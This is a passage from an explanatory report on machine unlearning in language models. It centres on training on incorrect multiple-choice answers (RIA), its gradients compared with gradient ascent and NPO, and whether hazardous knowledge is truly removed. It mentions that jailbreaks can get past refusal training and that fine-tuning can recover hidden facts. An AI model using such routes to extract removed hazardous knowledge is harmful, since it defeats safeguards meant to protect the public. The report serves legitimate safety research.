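# Unlearning by training on incorrect answers: the RIA objective and whether it removes knowledge

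## What unlearning is and how multiple-choice questions measure it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen piece of knowledge. Random Incorrect Answer (RIA) attempts this through ordinary training of a language model on statements that assert the wrong options of a multiple-choice question. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether RIA and better-known methods remove knowledge or only hide it. A model that has stopped giving the right answer may still carry the fact in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs.

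### Tokens, loss and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score, or logit, of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

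Answering a question is a special case of this. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The prompt ends with "A:", and the most probable next token should be "Charles". When that is appended and the model is run again, the most probable token should be "Darwin". In this setting, a model has the fact if its weights make those tokens probable in that context. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that knowledge in these models is distributed and entangled across the parameters. A developer therefore can't look up an entry for Darwin and delete it.

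The weights get their values from prediction practice. At each position in a training text, the model produces its probabilities and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is

$$L = -\log p(\text{actual next token})$$

If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, and at 1 it is zero. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that would lower the loss. Developers first do this on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen body of text.

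The training loss does not depend on whether the text is true, and RIA relies on this. Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, but fine-tuning a model on the sentence "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1978" will shift probability towards 1978 through the same mechanism by which it learned 1975.

### Why developers want models to forget

One motive for unlearning is to prevent misuse. Deeb and Roger start from the worry that models know things that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Another motive is privacy. Under laws such as the European Union's GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their data, but Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that deleting the database record doesn't remove what a model memorised from it. A third motive is copyright. Regulators and courts are already involved.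 In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) cite newspapers' lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, and a 15 million euro fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later overturned.

Barez and colleagues think unlearning is better suited to protecting privacy than to preventing misuse. A privacy request concerns identifiable data, but a model might rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge that nobody wanted to delete. That problem is in addition to the one this report examines, which is whether a method can remove even a single isolated fact from the weights.

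The clean solution is to remove the unwanted material from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, that means paying for pretraining again, so people look for cheaper methods.

Developers already use refusal training as an inexpensive safeguard. They fine-tune the model on examples of dangerous requests being politely refused, which makes it more likely to refuse similar requests. This changes how the model responds, but nothing in the examples trains it to lose the dangerous fact itself, and a user who finds a prompt that doesn't trigger the refusal (a "jailbreak") may still get that fact. Deeb and Roger therefore want to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights altogether. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, raise the same objection to systems that screen incoming questions and leave the model unmodified, because the information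 is still in the model and new attacks can extract it.

### Forget sets and retain sets

An unlearning experiment needs two collections of material. The forget set holds the facts the model should lose. The retain set holds material on which it should perform as before. Most methods that work by further training then minimise some version of an objective that Xu and colleagues write, leaving aside an optional term that keeps the weights near their old values, as

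$$J = \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain loss is usually plain cross-entropy on the retain set. Methods differ in their forget loss. The coefficients $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ weight the forget and retain losses, respectively.

The retain set measures what else the model loses during unlearning. Scrambling all the weights would make the model forget the year of Juan Carlos's accession, but it would also leave the model unable to produce a sentence. Barez and colleagues therefore include unchanged performance on unrelated tasks in their definition of unlearning. In practice some damage is normal, and an experimenter has to decide how much to accept. Accepting more damage can allow a method to reach a lower forget score, so a forget score is close to meaningless without a retain score.

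A convenient forget set can also leave out some of the records that taught the model a fact, as Xu and colleagues note, because the model may have learned it from any number of pages that nobody can list. The goal is therefore to stop the model from producing the fact, rather than to lower the probability of particular sentences. The usual test is to ask the model about the fact.

### Scoring a question with four options

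Deeb and Roger's questions about twentieth-century events include one on when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. The options are (A) 1975, (B) 1978, (C) 1971 and (D) 1973. The standard scoring procedure comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The prompt contains the question and the options and ends with "Answer:". The model's answer is whichever of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" it gives the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

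This procedure discards much of the information in the model's probabilities. A model that gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.3 gets the same credit as one that gives A 0.99. If A falls from 0.4 to 0.29 while B stays at 0.3, the answer changes from right to wrong, even though the model's tendency to answer 1975 has only weakened. The procedure also ignores tokens other than the four letters, so a model receives a score even when its most likely next word begins a refusal.

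Someone guessing blindly among four options will be right 25% of the time on average, so people compare scores with this chance level. Over $n$ questions, a guesser's accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / n}$. This is about 3.5 percentage points for 157 questions, the size of the sets on which Deeb and Roger measure accuracy. A guesser would score between 18% and 32% about 95% of the time, so a score of 30% on a set that small is no evidence of knowledge. A score far below 25% does not mean deeper ignorance, because a guesser would be very unlikely to miss the right answer that often.

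Studies of unlearning often use two sets of questions, MMLU and WMDP. MMLU, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues, tests general knowledge and reasoning with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which uses 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues filtered out sensitive information, assuming that a model that does badly on closely related material will also do badly on the dangerous material.

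A model could lose every relevant fact and still score above the 25% expected by chance on the full biology part of WMDP. The longest option is correct in 42% of the questions, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), so always picking it would beat chance without any knowledge of biology. The same paper examined 172 questions that a small model, gemma-2b-it, answered correctly under every ordering of the options. The model still answered 39 of them correctly under every ordering when the question was removed from the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) addresses this problem with a reduced set of 868 biology questions that excludes those open to such shortcuts.

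A model can also score at chance on facts it has learned. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model, beats chance on MMLU only when it is scored on the text of the options instead of their letters. On a synthetic test that required only picking the letter next to a given token, with no factual knowledge, the 7-billion version scored no better than chance and the 70-billion version scored above it, so the smaller model's trouble was with the format. Unlearning could plausibly cause the same trouble in a model that used to handle letters well, which is another reason to check its accuracy on retained questions in the same format.

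### Removed, hidden or displaced

Li and colleagues applied CUT, a method that alters a model's internal activations on hazardous text, to a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above chance, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The small change on MMLU makes it unlikely that the model had simply broken or lost the ability to answer with letters, but it doesn't show whether the model still has the biology knowledge. Li and colleagues note that a model may have more knowledge than its outputs reveal, so they also examined the model's internals.

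The knowledge may have been *removed*, meaning that it is no longer in the weights. Deeb and Roger give this a precise sense with a thought experiment about the World Health Organization, which dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 and the training text had reflected that. If unlearning really removes the fact, then the weights at the end should not be predictably different in the two cases. They may differ because training involves randomness, but not because the answer differed. Writing $Y$ for the true answer, $\theta$ for the weights after the original training and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

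$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. Zero means that someone holding the unlearned weights, with unlimited skill at reading them, could do no better than guess between 1948 and 1949. The definition makes sense only for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. No procedure could make a competent model unable to rule out the WHO's having started a million years ago.

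Shankar and colleagues define true forgetting differently, as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it. Failing this demanding standard does not show that any particular fact is still recoverable, because a model could have lost the WHO's founding date entirely and still differ from the retrained model in many unrelated ways. Deeb and Roger's condition is more useful for judging whether RIA removes knowledge, although nobody can compute it directly for a real model, so every experiment has to approximate it.

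Alternatively, the knowledge may be *hidden*, meaning that it is still in the weights but the model doesn't express it. The model might have learned to answer badly whenever a question touches on the forget set's subject, while whatever produced the right answers remains intact. Refusal is the familiar case, but the model may also just answer wrongly.

A method that teaches false answers may instead *displace* the fact, meaning that the new wrong answers outweigh the original association without erasing it. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) introduced this idea in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*. They describe a model's knowledge as a graph that links subjects to facts about them, and argue that training on incorrect or irrelevant information adds links without cutting the old one. Probability moves from the true answer to a limited number of distractors, so a question that rules out those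 distractors could bring the true answer back.

Suppose a model gives the year 1975 a score of 4 and the years 1971, 1973 and 1978 a score of 1 each. If only these four years compete, the formula for token probabilities gives 1975 about 87%. Suppose training on the three wrong years then raises each of their scores to 5 and leaves the score for 1975 unchanged. The probability of 1975 drops to about 11%, and the model gets the question wrong. But if the question instead offers 1975 with three years that were not in the training data, each still with a score of 1, its probability is again about 87%. Real training would almost certainly change the score for 1975 too, and only experiments can show by how much. The example shows only that accuracy can fall a lot with no loss of the original association.

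The model still contains both hidden and displaced facts, but different tests are likely to recover them. If the model has learned not to answer, undoing that habit should help, while a fact displaced by wrong answers calls for a question that rules those answers out. Both can happen at once, since training might somewhat weaken the link to 1975 and also add wrong answers that compete with what is left.

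Accuracy measured right after unlearning can't distinguish these possibilities, since any of them can produce the same 25%. Deeb and Roger therefore fine-tuned the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and checked whether other, independent ones came back.

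## How the RIA objective is built and trained

RIA produces the unlearned model used in a retraining test. It needs multiple-choice questions with their answer keys, some retain text and an ordinary fine-tuning program. Deeb and Roger ran it mainly on Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. In the blog post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger explains the hope behind such methods, which is that a model that can't distinguish its fake facts from its real ones is almost as limited as one that has no facts on the topic. RIA is about the simplest way to try this.

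### From a question to false statements

For the question about Juan Carlos I, the answer key marks 1975 as correct, which leaves 1978, 1971 and 1973 as the wrong options. RIA needs a plain statement for each of them. Deeb and Roger had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite their questions as plain text, and one of its versions of the true fact is "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975." Putting the wrong years into that sentence gives three training examples:

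- Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1978.
- Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1971.
- Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1973.

The year 1975 appears in none of them, and nothing marks them as false.

RIA trains on every wrong option, each in its own text, even though its name includes the word "random". *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares RIA with a new unlearning method, and its appendix expands the abbreviation as "Reinforcing Incorrect Answers", which fits better. The original name isn't entirely wrong, because drawing one of the three wrong options with equal probability at each step would give an expected loss equal to the average over all three. Using every option gives the same objective without the sampling noise.

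The 785 questions in the Years data yield 2,355 false statements if each wrong option gets one text. Deeb and Roger's published examples include three phrasings of each true fact, but they don't show whether each wrong option also gets three, which would make 7,065 false statements.

Dates suit this scheme unusually well, because Juan Carlos can't have become king in both 1975 and 1978. In other questions, a wrong option may not contradict the right answer. One WMDP question asks about the downsides of carrying out an attack with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. The correct answer is its high detection rate, and one wrong option is "Limited Exploit Options". Both could be true, so a model could learn that Metasploit has few exploits without forgetting that its attacks are easy to detect. Another wrong option, that the framework is publicly accessible, is true but doesn't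 answer the question. Wrong options can also overlap. An MMLU question about the resistance of a coil in a measuring instrument has "high" as its answer and "low", "very low" and "almost zero" as the alternatives, so training on the three false statements teaches the model much the same thing each time.

### The loss

Deeb and Roger describe RIA in words and print an equation only for gradient difference. Replacing that equation's forget term with the ordinary loss on the false statements gives

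$$L_{\text{RIA}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{q \in F}\frac{1}{|W_q|}\sum_{w \in W_q} \ell_\theta(s_{q,w}) + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $F$ is the forget set, $W_q$ is the set of wrong options for question $q$, and $s_{q,w}$ is the statement that asserts option $w$. The loss $\ell_\theta$ on a statement is the mean cross-entropy over its tokens. Both terms of the objective have a plus sign, so training lowers both. Gradient ascent instead puts a minus sign in front of the loss on the true statement.

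Suppose each year is a single token, and the model completes "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in" with 1975 at a probability of 0.70, 1978 at 0.10, and 1971 and 1973 at 0.05 each. The average loss on the three wrong years is about 2.76. If training raises each of them to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39 and the probability of 1975, the correct year, falls to at most 0.25, even though the forget term doesn't include it.

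For the retain term on the Years and WMDP questions, Deeb and Roger used Fineweb-edu, a large collection of educational web text. For MMLU, they divided the subjects into ten categories and used five as the retain set. When the retain coefficient $\alpha$ is 0, the model trains only on false statements. A large $\alpha$ keeps the model's behaviour close to the original and may leave the facts largely intact.

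$\alpha$ has no standard value. Deeb and Roger tuned it to get low accuracy on the forget set, and in their main results they allowed retain accuracy to drop by at most 5% of its original value. A model that started at 60% on the retained questions could therefore go down to 57%. They also report results with limits of 10%, 30% and 100%.

Their paper gives the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rates and the number of passes for the retraining test, but not for RIA itself. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for these in the released code. The settings Guo and colleagues report are a learning rate of $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ and a retain coefficient of 2. On the Years data, their RIA run took 8 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for gradient difference and 24 for gradient ascent. RIA processes more texts per question, so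 the shorter time probably reflects a shorter training schedule rather than a method that needs less computation.

### Plain text in training, multiple choice in testing

RIA's training texts contain no lettered options, while the test is entirely multiple choice. Deeb and Roger used different formats on purpose, because unlearning should affect the fact and not just one way of asking about it. Accuracy falls only if training on sentences that give the coronation year as 1978 changes how the model chooses between "A" and "B". If accuracy stays high, the false statements may still have changed what the model writes in prose.

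Other researchers have since used this kind of conversion to study other unlearning methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) builds its forget sets from 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, with three short declarative sentences for each question.

A variant of RIA could train on the letters directly. It would show the model the question with all four options and raise the probability of each wrong letter after "Answer:":

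$$L_{\text{letter}} = -\frac{1}{3}\sum_{w \in \{B, C, D\}} \log p_\theta(w \mid \text{question and options})$$

Training on incorrect answer letters would probably lower the test score faster, since training and test would match. But the model could then reduce the loss on every question at once by learning to give any letter except the right one, which requires knowing the right answer. Such a rule is less useful in the plain-text version, because knowing that the answer is 1975 doesn't reveal which three other years the question's writer picked.

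*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) reports a related shortcut. When the forget and retain data differed substantially in format, the model could learn to choose its output by the prompt's format alone, without unlearning the concept. Training on letters with web pages as the retain set would create the same risk. The published recipe also carries this risk because it pairs one-sentence statements with long web pages, but if the model changed its behavior only on one-sentence statements, its multiple-choice score would not fall.

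It isn't clear which version Guo and colleagues ran. Their loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

where $x_i$ is the question and $\hat{y}_i$ stands for its incorrect options. The formula fits letters as well as full answers, and unlike Deeb and Roger's plain statements, it conditions on the question. The two groups may therefore have trained their models differently under the same name.

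The choice between letters and text can affect results. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model restored its original accuracy when the fine-tuning and scoring used the answer's letter, but not to a similar extent when they used the answer's text. That experiment did not involve RIA. Deeb and Roger published a comparison of training formats only for gradient difference, not for RIA, and Roger wrote in his post that the format mostly doesn't change the conclusions.

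### Restricting the loss to the year

A false training sentence shares most of its text with the correct version. In "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1978", only the year is wrong, so the loss on the earlier tokens carries no information about the date. Deeb and Roger suspected that such tokens might interfere with unlearning, so they repeated RIA and gradient difference with the loss computed only on the year. They found no significant difference from computing it on the whole sentence.

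This is not very surprising for RIA, because training on the opening words just gives the model more practice at a phrase it can already produce. Yao and colleagues did find that computing the loss on the response alone was much more effective, but they were training on harmful questions and answers, where the prompt can make up a large share of the text.

The restriction also removes useful training signal from phrasings that put the year first, such as another of GPT-4o's versions, "In 1975, Juan Carlos I assumed the role of King of Spain." A language model predicts from left to right, so the loss on the year here only affects what the model predicts after "In". The model learns the link between the year and the king from the later tokens, which the restricted loss ignores. If the false statements included this phrasing, the year-only version had fewer useful examples and still did about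 as well.

The restriction also does not isolate the false part exactly. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits 1975 into "197" and "5". All three wrong years then begin with the correct token "197", so RIA trains the model to produce that token along with an incorrect last digit.

Deeb and Roger give no accuracy figures for this check. They estimate that their accuracies after retraining are uncertain by up to about 5.5 percentage points, so they could easily have missed an effect of a few points. The check also works only for facts that occupy a few tokens. GPT-4o's text about Metasploit's detection rate is two sentences long and includes an explanation of what the rate means for an attacker, so there is no short span to single out.

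### Earlier methods that train on wrong answers

Training on wrong labels began as a way to make image classifiers forget. A classifier sorts images into a fixed number of classes, so a wrong label is easy to obtain. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) used this method as a baseline, assigning random labels to the images to be forgotten and then fine-tuning on the whole dataset. On the forgotten images, the classifier's probabilities were usually spread about as widely as in blind guessing, which differed from the paper's prediction for a model that had never seen them. This difference could reveal which images had been forgotten.

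In *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020), Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh proposed relabelling as a method in its own right, to "muddy the model's understanding" of sensitive data. To make a model forget particular images, they replaced those images in the training set with a few copies that had randomly chosen incorrect labels, then trained the model briefly on the result. Later variants use more wrong labels per image. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) relabels each image several times, and Successive Random Labels draws new labels on every pass through the data. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) compared 18 methods and found that Successive Random Labels did not consistently outperform the others across datasets.

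The closest ancestor of RIA is the method in *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning* (Li and Ghosh, 2023). To remove one image from a classifier with $k$ classes, the method as formally defined adds $k-1$ copies of the image, one for each wrong label, and feeds them to the model in a single batch. For a handwritten 7, the copies are labeled with every digit except 7. With four classes, this gives three wrong labels, as in RIA. The word "random" is misleading in both names because both methods use every wrong label.

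Li and Ghosh, however, wanted their classifier to label the removed images about as accurately as one retrained without them. After they removed 600 images, it still labelled 97.67% of those images correctly, against 99.00% for the retrained classifier. A classifier that has never seen a particular 7 can usually recognise it from other 7s, but a language model that had never read about Juan Carlos could not work out 1975 in the same way. Success on images is therefore weak evidence that wrong answers remove facts, and Li and Ghosh treated the removal as "self-explanatory" instead of testing for it. They also found that the choice of optimiser mattered a great deal. With Adam, a common optimiser, accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing at every learning rate they tried, while with AdaDelta it did not drop, so the missing details of RIA's training are important.

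Yao and colleagues applied a version of the idea to language models in 2023. Their "random mismatch" loss trains the model to answer harmful prompts with responses taken from unrelated, harmless data, rather than with false answers as RIA does. They used it alongside gradient ascent and a retain term. On OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, adding the mismatch loss to gradient ascent improved the quality score on ordinary prompts from −3.84 to −2.98, but the rate of harmful answers to the unlearned prompts rose from 1% to 6%. Yao and colleagues think training on grammatical text helped the model stay coherent. RIA also trains on grammatical text but doesn't use gradient ascent.

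However, they preferred the model to give no answer rather than a false one. They therefore criticised a method by Eldan and Russinovich, who fine-tuned a model towards the outputs it might have given had it never been trained on the Harry Potter books. They warned that such a model might call Harry Potter an actor or a writer.

Model editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, also uses deliberately false targets. An edit might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it succeeds if the model then answers "Rome". RIA is not meant to teach the model that Juan Carlos became king in 1978, and its three training sentences contradict one another about the year.

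## How RIA's gradients differ from gradient ascent

RIA and gradient ascent both make the correct answer less probable, but they change the model's scores in different ways. As a simple example, suppose the model could complete "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in" only with 1975, 1978, 1971 or 1973.

### Both gradients over four options

Let $z_j$ be the logit of option $j$ and $p_j$ its probability. The gradient of a loss with respect to $z_j$ is the rate at which the loss changes as $z_j$ increases. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the logit and a negative one raises it.

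For ordinary training on option $k$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - [j = k]$$

where the bracket is 1 if $j$ is the trained option and 0 otherwise. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021), a paper on text generation, gives the same result for a whole vocabulary. RIA averages this loss over the three wrong options, so the bracket averages to 1/3 for each wrong option $w$ and to 0 for the correct option $c$:

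$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{RIA}}}{\partial z_c} = p_c \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{RIA}}}{\partial z_w} = p_w - \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Gradient ascent minimises $\log p_c$, which is the ordinary loss on the correct option with its sign reversed:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{GA}}}{\partial z_c} = 1 - p_c \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{GA}}}{\partial z_w} = -p_w$$

Here are the values for a model that knows the answer well:

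| Option | Probability | RIA gradient | Gradient ascent gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 (correct) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1978 | 0.08 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| 1971 | 0.05 | −0.28 | −0.05 |
| 1973 | 0.02 | −0.31 | −0.02 |

At this point RIA lowers the logit of the correct answer, 1975, almost six times as much as gradient ascent does. One step of size 1 on the logits lowers the probability of 1975 from 0.85 to about 0.65 under RIA and to 0.82 under gradient ascent. Once that probability has fallen to 0.01, gradient ascent has the larger gradient on the logit, 0.99 compared with 0.01 for RIA.

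The relative sizes of the gradients within a batch matter more than their absolute sizes, because common optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel the gradient's overall scale. If a batch contains one question the model still answers confidently and one whose answer it has already forgotten, RIA's update comes mostly from the first. Gradient ascent's update comes mostly from the second, even though that answer no longer needs to be unlearned.

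### Where the probability goes

Under gradient ascent, the gap between the logits of two wrong options, say 1978 and 1973, grows at a rate equal to the difference between their probabilities. Under RIA, it shrinks at the same rate. So gradient ascent strengthens any preference the model already had among the wrong answers, while RIA weakens it.

The effect is large by the end of training. Suppose gradient ascent runs in very small steps from the starting point in the table until the probability of 1975 falls to 0.01. Then 1978 reaches about 0.89, 1971 reaches 0.08, and 1973 ends slightly below its original 0.02, so the model now confidently gives what was its second choice. When RIA brings 1975 down to 0.01, each wrong year has about 0.33.

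*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how single training examples change a model's predictions, calls this the squeezing effect. In a simplified model with fixed features and one trainable output layer, the thesis finds that a gradient ascent step always raises the probability of the most likely remaining option. The effect becomes stronger as the target answer becomes less likely, so it worsens if gradient ascent continues after the model has stopped giving that answer.

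In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) criticize gradient ascent for indiscriminately raising all the other tokens in a large vocabulary. "Squeezing" seems a better description of this gradient, because the formula raises every other logit in proportion to the token's current probability. An unlikely token's logit therefore rises very little, and the token can lose probability overall, as 1973 does above.

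In real text, the most likely alternative to a true sentence is often the same fact in other words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found this with negative preference optimisation, a gentler variant of gradient ascent. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, which researchers first teach to a model by fine-tuning. One original answer was that Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, the probability of that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06 on their measure, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

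RIA avoids some of this because its training texts specify the replacements. Another small experiment in the thesis, using a 16-token vocabulary and random training sequences, supports the idea that training on several targets spreads probability out. Ordinary training alone made the predictions flatter, while pairing it with an equal amount of gradient ascent made them more peaked.

Unlike gradient ascent, RIA needs replacement answers to train on. Yao and colleagues chose gradient ascent partly because it needs only examples of what the model should stop producing, and they had no examples of good answers. Multiple-choice questions already come with wrong answers, which RIA uses as the replacements.

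### When the push stops

RIA's loss has a lower bound of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, which corresponds to the three wrong options sharing all the probability equally. A model with finite logits can get arbitrarily close to this bound but never reach it, since the correct option always keeps some probability. Its logit therefore keeps falling relative to the others, but more and more slowly, with the gap growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

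Gradient ascent has no such floor, because $\log p_c$ goes to minus infinity as $p_c$ goes to zero. The gap grows linearly. With equal small steps from the starting point in the table, RIA lowers the correct year's probability to 0.25 somewhat sooner than gradient ascent, but needs about ten times as many steps to lower it to 0.01. Gradient ascent speeds up between those two probabilities, and its gradient then stays near its maximum size.

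This is harmless in a model that consists of four numbers. But a language model uses the same weights for everything else, so pushing endlessly against one answer eventually damages its other outputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. When they ran plain gradient ascent on TOFU, general performance fell quickly to zero and the model produced gibberish. Even when it had to forget only 1% of TOFU's fictional authors, its resemblance to a model that had never seen them peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply. Users therefore have to stop at the right moment, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict it. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, saw the loss on retained material climb into the hundreds within roughly ten steps of gradient ascent on a 1-billion-parameter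 model.

A collapsed model can also appear to have unlearned successfully. In another of Li and Wang's tests, a model trained by gradient ascent answered a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating the word "always", and scored zero on all three of TOFU's measures of remaining knowledge.

RIA's shrinking gradient protects the model, but it might also leave unlearning incomplete. Yin and colleagues studied 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3 and measured the margin between the correct token and its strongest competitor. In 41 of 42 cases, this margin remained higher than in a model trained without the forget set, and models with higher margins tended to relearn more after fine-tuning on 20 forgotten examples. They attribute the remaining margin partly to losses whose gradients vanish as the correct token becomes unlikely. They did not test RIA, but its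 gradient of $p_c$ vanishes in the same way.

Their figures suggest, however, that fading is only part of the explanation. The push on the correct token fades under negative preference optimisation but not under gradient difference. Yet after the same fine-tuning, the model unlearned with gradient difference recovered more of the forgotten text (0.43 against 0.35 on a measure of overlap with the true answers), so a push that doesn't fade doesn't guarantee that a model won't relearn.

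### From four options to a whole vocabulary

The calculation so far covers only the four options, but Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Suppose again that each year is a single token, and that the model gives 1975 a probability of 0.70, the three wrong years 0.20 between them and all other tokens the remaining 0.10. RIA's target is still 1/3 for each wrong year and is zero for every other token. The gradient on each token with a zero target equals that token's probability, which is 0.70 for 1975 and perhaps 0.02 for 1976.

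RIA pushes 1975 down hardest because it is the most probable token outside the three targets, not because it is the correct answer. If the model had wrongly given 1976 the highest probability, RIA would mainly have suppressed 1976. Gradient ascent lowers 1975 because it is the correct answer, and it raises 1976 along with everything else that was already plausible.

Gradient ascent also affects the rest of the sentence. On "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", it lowers the probability of "Spain" after "King of", and the gradient from such a word grows as the model gets worse at predicting it. RIA barely changes the probabilities of these words, which should favour it. However, in Deeb and Roger's check, which used gradient difference, restricting the loss to the year made no significant difference to either method. A retain term may already prevent most of the damage.

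Training changes the logits only indirectly, by adjusting weights, and the adjustments that lower the logit for 1975 in this sentence also affect other sentences. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues measured such a side effect for negative preference optimisation. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the unlearned model gave tokens that also occurred in the forget set a probability 0.12 lower on average than a model that had never seen the forget set. For some tokens, the probability went from nearly 1 to 0.

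*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that gradient ascent can make the correct answer improbable by lowering its logit or by raising the others. Both changes occur in the four-option model, under gradient ascent and under RIA. By the time RIA has reduced the probability of 1975 to 0.01, the logit for 1975 has fallen by about 4.9 and the wrong years' logits have risen by about 1.6 on average. RIA's gradient alone would therefore not produce the extreme form of displacement, in which the logit for 1975 stays unchanged. But a real model could lower that logit by weakening the link between Juan Carlos and 1975 or by adding something new that counteracts it, and the gradient on the logit is the same in both cases.

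### Restraining gradient ascent

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on retained text. In the form Deeb and Roger use, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

and setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives plain gradient ascent. As the model gets worse at the retained text, the retain term's gradient grows, and with a large enough $\alpha$ it can hold the weights in place. The combined loss still has no lower bound, since the model can always gain by making the forgotten text less likely, provided the retained text doesn't suffer too much. Cha and colleagues found that performance still degraded as training went on, and they regard the retain term as falling short of a fundamental solution.

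Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the forget loss itself. For our single prediction it is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_c}{p_c^{0}}$$

where $p_c^0$ is the correct answer's probability before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is gradient ascent's multiplied by a weight:

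$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r$ is 1, so $W$ is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. If $p_c$ then falls from 0.85 to 0.01, $W$ with $\beta = 1$ is about 0.02. The gradient on the correct logit is then 0.02, compared with 0.99 for gradient ascent and 0.01 for RIA. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO's gradient on that logit is still about 0.77. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

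Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier, under some conditions on the data, that the weights move away from their starting values linearly in the number of training steps with gradient ascent, but only logarithmically with NPO. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only tested method that forgot 10% of the authors to their standard while largely keeping the model's other abilities. But NPO only multiplies gradient ascent's gradient by a number, which doesn't change its direction. For a single prediction, it still moves probability to whatever was already likely, which fits the answer about writing in English.

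Cha and colleagues' alternative, the inverted hinge loss, makes use of that tendency. Training minimises $1 + p_c - p_v$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct token and $p_v$ is that of the most probable other token. The loss is designed to raise $p_v$, and it can't go below zero. RIA instead raises the probability of answers that a question writer chose, regardless of how probable they were under the model.

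### Lowering the true answer and raising alternatives together

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues objected that NPO gives the model no guidance on how to answer the forgotten questions. Their *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced AltPO, which supplies some. The model itself writes several plausible false answers to each question, and training then raises each of these relative to the true one. For an alternative $w$, the loss is

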